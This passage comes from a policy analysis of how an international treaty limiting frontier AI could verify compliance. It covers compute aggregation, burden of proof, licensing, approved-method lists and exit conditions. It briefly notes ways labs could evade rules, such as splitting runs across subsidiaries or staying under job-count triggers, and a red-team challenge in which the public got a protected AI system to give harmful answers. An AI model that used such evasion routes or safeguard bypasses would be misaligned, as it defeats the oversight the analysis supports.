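Most records would not distinguish the interpretability project from the optimizer experiments, since both teams use the same agents, code and chips. The most useful difference is what each job measures. An optimizer experiment reports the model's error after a fixed amount of computing, while an interpretability job might report how well the team's explanation predicts the model's behavior. But the interpretability team would probably record the error too, to check that its changes hadn't damaged the model,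 so a large speedup would appear in its logs even if nobody was looking for one.

### Adding up related runs

The draft's clause on hyperparameter searches doesn't specify how inspectors should decide which runs belong together. The 400 experiments might consist of 20 projects with 20 experiments each.

| What inspectors add together | Total FLOP | Result under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 × 10¹⁹ | No report |
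| Each project's experiments | 10²¹ | No report |
| The month's experiments | 2 × 10²² | Advance report, written approval, listed techniques only |
| A year of such experiments | 2.4 × 10²³ | The same |
| All training in two such months, large runs included | 1.04 × 10²⁴ | Over the ceiling |

Adding up compute by project changes nothing, although 10²¹ FLOP is about what half of the innovations in Barnett's study needed. If compute is added up by month, the total passes the reporting threshold at the 201st experiment, about halfway through the month. Because developers must report a run before they start it, the laboratory would have to register the whole series on the first day. The inspectors would then have to refuse any experiment that tests a method missing from the approved list, and most of the experiments are meant to test such methods. The laboratory's research on algorithms would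 largely stop, and no inspector would have to ask about its purpose.

This rule would not restrict the hospital group, which could repeat its optimizer experiment of 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP more than 800 times before reaching the threshold. But it could stop a university where 250 students each ran one unrelated experiment of 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a shared cluster. The laboratory might avoid the rule by dividing the 400 experiments among three subsidiaries, each using a total of about 6.7 × 10²¹ FLOP.

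Drafters would therefore need a test for whether runs are related. Shared accounts and shared code are weak evidence at a university, where strangers often share both. Stronger evidence would be that the result of one run shaped the next. People may decide what to run next in a conversation that nobody writes down, but a research agent usually leaves a record. Its session log might show that it opened the results of run 200 and then wrote the settings for run 201.

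The research ban raises a similar question about forecasts. Suppose each of the 400 changes has a 1% chance of dramatically reducing the computing that a frontier model needs. A reviewer who looked at any one experiment would say that such a result was unlikely. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

A reviewer who looked at the whole series would therefore call the result almost certain. Neither reviewer has made a mistake, so the draft would have to specify whether "research that would materially advance" AI means a single experiment or a program of experiments.

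### Who has to prove what

When the records don't settle a case, the side with the burden of proof loses. Most of the 400 experiments would go ahead if inspectors had to prove that they would advance general AI capability, but most would stop if the laboratory had to prove that they wouldn't. Under combined rules, an event that inspectors can count triggers a question about purpose, and the rules specify who must answer it.

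The November draft already does this for trade in chips and equipment. Sales of AI chips between member states have a presumption of approval, so an official needs a reason to block one. Sales to non-members have a presumption of denial. Sales of chipmaking equipment between members have no presumption in their favor, and the United States and China must both agree to them. Scher and colleagues explain that equipment is treated more strictly because the risk lasts longer. AI chips typically wear out or become obsolete within a few years, while a chip factory can keep producing them for much longer.

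### A trigger that obliges the operator to explain

A drafter could apply the same method to research agents. For example, if an account's agents edit training code and launch more than 50 training jobs in a month, a rule could require the operator to show within 30 days that the work has a permitted purpose. The rule itself would not ban any of the jobs.

In the hypothetical month, the experiments would set off the trigger and the interpretability project might, but the hospital group's 20 runs would not. A bank whose agents retrained two fraud detectors every night would exceed 50 jobs in the fourth week, but it could answer with a one-page description of its data and customers.

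The operator has to prove that its purpose is permitted. Data-center records can prove this when the permitted purpose is narrow, because the amount of computing, the type of data and the finished product should all fit the claimed purpose, as inspectors expect at a chemical plant. An operator could strengthen its claim by accepting a condition that would barely restrict an honest project. For example, the hospital group could promise not to use its optimizer on any model with more than a billion parameters, and inspectors could check that promise on monitored clusters.

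This design is most likely to fail with basic research. The interpretability team would have to prove that its work won't make training much cheaper, and nobody can prove that about work whose results are unknown. Officials could solve this by listing interpretability as a permitted purpose, but laboratories would then have a reason to label their optimizer research as interpretability.

The trigger is also easy to avoid, since an account could stop at 50 jobs or an engineer could submit them. And the design moves work onto lawful users. In the earlier example, where 99% of the classifier's flags were false, the people wrongly flagged would have to clear themselves. A large company has lawyers for this, but a university group might stop using agents.

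The default when an official misses the deadline matters as much as the trigger. If silence counts as approval, a laboratory can submit more explanations than the office can review, so that some are approved by default. If silence counts as refusal, delays at the office effectively ban the work awaiting approval.

### A list of approved training methods

An inspector who compares training code with the draft's list of approved techniques doesn't have to predict what a new method might do. The developer must show that each technique is on the list. Someone who invents a technique must persuade officials to add it, but the draft gives no standard for that decision.

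The list's entries would have to be neither too broad nor too narrow. An entry such as "gradient-based optimizers" would allow almost any new optimizer, including the hospital group's. An entry that specified the AdamW optimizer with particular settings would make a routine adjustment a breach. The draft partly addresses the problem of narrow entries by letting its technical body pre-approve small changes that a developer may make during a run.

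The research ban could also prohibit the tests that would show whether a technique is safe to list, leaving its inventor unable to make the case for it. Officials could run those tests themselves, but they would then be doing the research that the agreement exists to stop. New techniques would probably be added only rarely, which would suit the drafters' aim of a long halt. Slow additions would also delay techniques that make models safer or easier to understand, unless officials gave them a separate route to approval.

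The list would not restrict most of the work in the invented month. The large run uses listed methods, and each of the 400 experiments is too small to need them. The list would be a strong constraint only if another rule counted related runs together.

### Licenses with conditions

A license could allow the experiments within fixed limits. It might permit 400 runs a month of up to 10²⁰ FLOP each, on models with at most a billion parameters, and let agents edit only a named set of files. The laboratory might also have to send its results weekly and get a second license before using a new method in any run above 10²² FLOP. Inspectors could check each condition against logs.

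The laboratory has to justify the work before it gets the license, and afterwards the burden of proof shifts to the inspectors, who have to show that it broke a condition. Scher points out that registering research plans in advance also makes it harder for a laboratory to claim that it misunderstood the rules. If banned work took place, either the officials had misclassified a plan or the laboratory had evaded registration, which is itself a flagrant violation.

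Scher also suggests ways to make the laboratory's statements harder and riskier to falsify. High-risk organizations could keep meeting notes, code changes and computing records, which inspectors could request and compare with the organization's released products. At least five employees from different divisions could regularly sign a statement that no banned research was under way. The model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law that requires chief executives to certify financial reports personally and sets criminal penalties for false statements. Scher expects signed statements to be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

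Under a licensing rule, the applicant makes the forecast in the application, and it can still be wrong. Officials may approve too much because they depend on the applicant's explanation, or too little because they would be blamed for a dangerous discovery and get little credit for a useful one. A license also cannot undo a discovery. The condition on large runs would stop the laboratory from scaling up a new optimizer in a monitored data center, but it would not stop an employee from describing the optimizer to a rival. Finally, the application process favors large companies, which can spread its cost over many projects.

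### The Institute for Progress proposal

Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, propose incentives instead of a ban. If a company crossed a threshold for risky automated research, the incentives would encourage it to move computing power and staff into either of two areas. The first is wider use of existing AI, through inference and new applications. The second is research that makes further automation safer, by improving the models or making society more resilient.

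The Institute for Progress wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, to draft the guidelines. They would cover risk thresholds, the human oversight that automated research needs, the balance between capability and safety work, and plans for moving resources while keeping companies commercially viable. Crossing a threshold "would trigger consideration" of moving resources, but the move would not be automatic. The institute says that automation does not justify intervention yet, and that the main value is in government and industry planning together before intervention might be justified.

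The design is politically attractive. People who disagree about how far AI can automate research might still agree on a threshold, because a skeptic would expect nobody to reach it. The design also aims to leave lawful work alone. The institute's criteria for any intervention include targeting only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and not disadvantaging more cautious companies. The institute expects that research paced this way might still move much faster than it does today.

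The government would have to prove that a company had crossed a threshold and then decide what to do. Companies hold much of the evidence. The institute thinks they should publish figures such as the ratio of computing used for AI-designed experiments to that used for human-designed ones, and how often people review an agent's work, but it doesn't recommend a legal duty to disclose them. It would rely partly on government staff stationed inside the companies and on reports of risks and incidents that new laws might require. The government could therefore find that a company that published candid figures had crossed a threshold sooner than it could for an equally automated rival that didn't publish them.

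The choice of measure could decide whether a laboratory crosses a threshold. If agents designed 300 of the laboratory's 400 experiments and people designed everything else, AI-designed work would account for 75% of the computing for experiments but only about 3% of all the computing for training, because the large run uses much more. That work would exceed a 50% threshold on the first measure and fall far below it on the second. A threshold based on the pace of progress would have a similar problem. The institute notes that Anthropic's benchmarking suggested its recent models had set a faster trend, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August 2026.

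The reallocation could also fail in the invented month. The synthetic data service sells inference to outside customers, so an official might count it as wider use of existing AI and encourage the laboratory to expand it. Its customers could then use the data to train more capable models. Adding staff to the interpretability project would count as safety work, but the project might discover a more efficient way to train models. Officials would therefore have to forecast the effects of the new work as well as the old.

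The institute leaves open whether pacing should apply to research above a certain speed or to research aimed at particular capabilities, a choice between an activity rule and a purpose rule. It also warns that enforcing limits only in the United States could put American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. It suggests that the American and Chinese governments use their new dialogue to develop guidelines jointly and discuss which verification technologies they would accept.

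### Revising the rules and lifting them

Each of these designs depends on numbers or lists that will go out of date. The draft's 30-day emergency power covers the compute thresholds and the boundaries of restricted research, but doesn't explicitly cover the list of approved techniques. If a listed technique proved much more powerful than expected, the head of the technical body could use the emergency power to lower the threshold for every run, but might have to use the ordinary procedure to remove the technique from the list.

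If the United States and China can't agree to keep an emergency change, the old rule returns, even if that rule had become dangerous. Drafters could instead let emergency restrictions continue until both countries agreed to end them, but one country could then use a supposed emergency to hold back the other's industry.

Drafters have given much less thought to how an agreement should end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined the exit clauses of agreements including the START nuclear treaty, the ABM Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris climate agreement. None set specific criteria for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly covered how one country could leave.

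Finke distinguishes relaxation conditions, which would raise a compute limit in steps, from termination conditions, which would end the agreement. The possible conditions differ in much the same way as activity and purpose rules. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but has little to do with whether AI has become safer. Progress in preparedness, meaning safety research and society's ability to cope, tracks the risk much better but is harder to verify. Scher and colleagues' suggested conditions for lifting their halt mostly concern preparedness, including strong controls on misuse and an established consensus that alignment methods work.

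Even a measurable safety test can mislead. Finke describes one in which well-rewarded testers spent 3,000 hours in total trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. An agreement that had relaxed its limits because of the first result would have done so too early. An absence of AI accidents would be even weaker evidence, since the restrictions might be the reason for it, and someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could cause an accident on purpose.

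Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would write the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. The default again determines who has the burden of proof. Under Finke's plan, countries that wanted to keep the limits would have to persuade the others. Scher and colleagues' halt would continue until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, so countries that wanted to lift it would have to make the case.

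A known expiry date would also give laboratories a reason to prepare. If the invented laboratory ran 400 unreported experiments a month for five years, it would have results from 24,000 experiments when the ceiling ended, having used 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Finke accepts that developers might prepare this way and that the parties might have to widen the restrictions to cover it.

A country could also leave early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. Finke made the period short enough for members to respond if a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips to catch up and started building a data center, since the fastest construction of a frontier site so far took around four months. But four months gives the remaining members little time. A departing country that already had large data centers would have nothing to build, so the notice would help the others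 only if their inspectors could stay at those sites until the last day.

Finke's analysis concerns a limit on compute, which governments can raise a little at a time and lower again if something goes wrong. A research ban is harder to relax in steps. If a government lets people publish a training method and later restores the ban, people will still know the method. If an agreement combined the two, the parties could raise the compute limit first and test the resulting models while keeping the ban on research into new methods.
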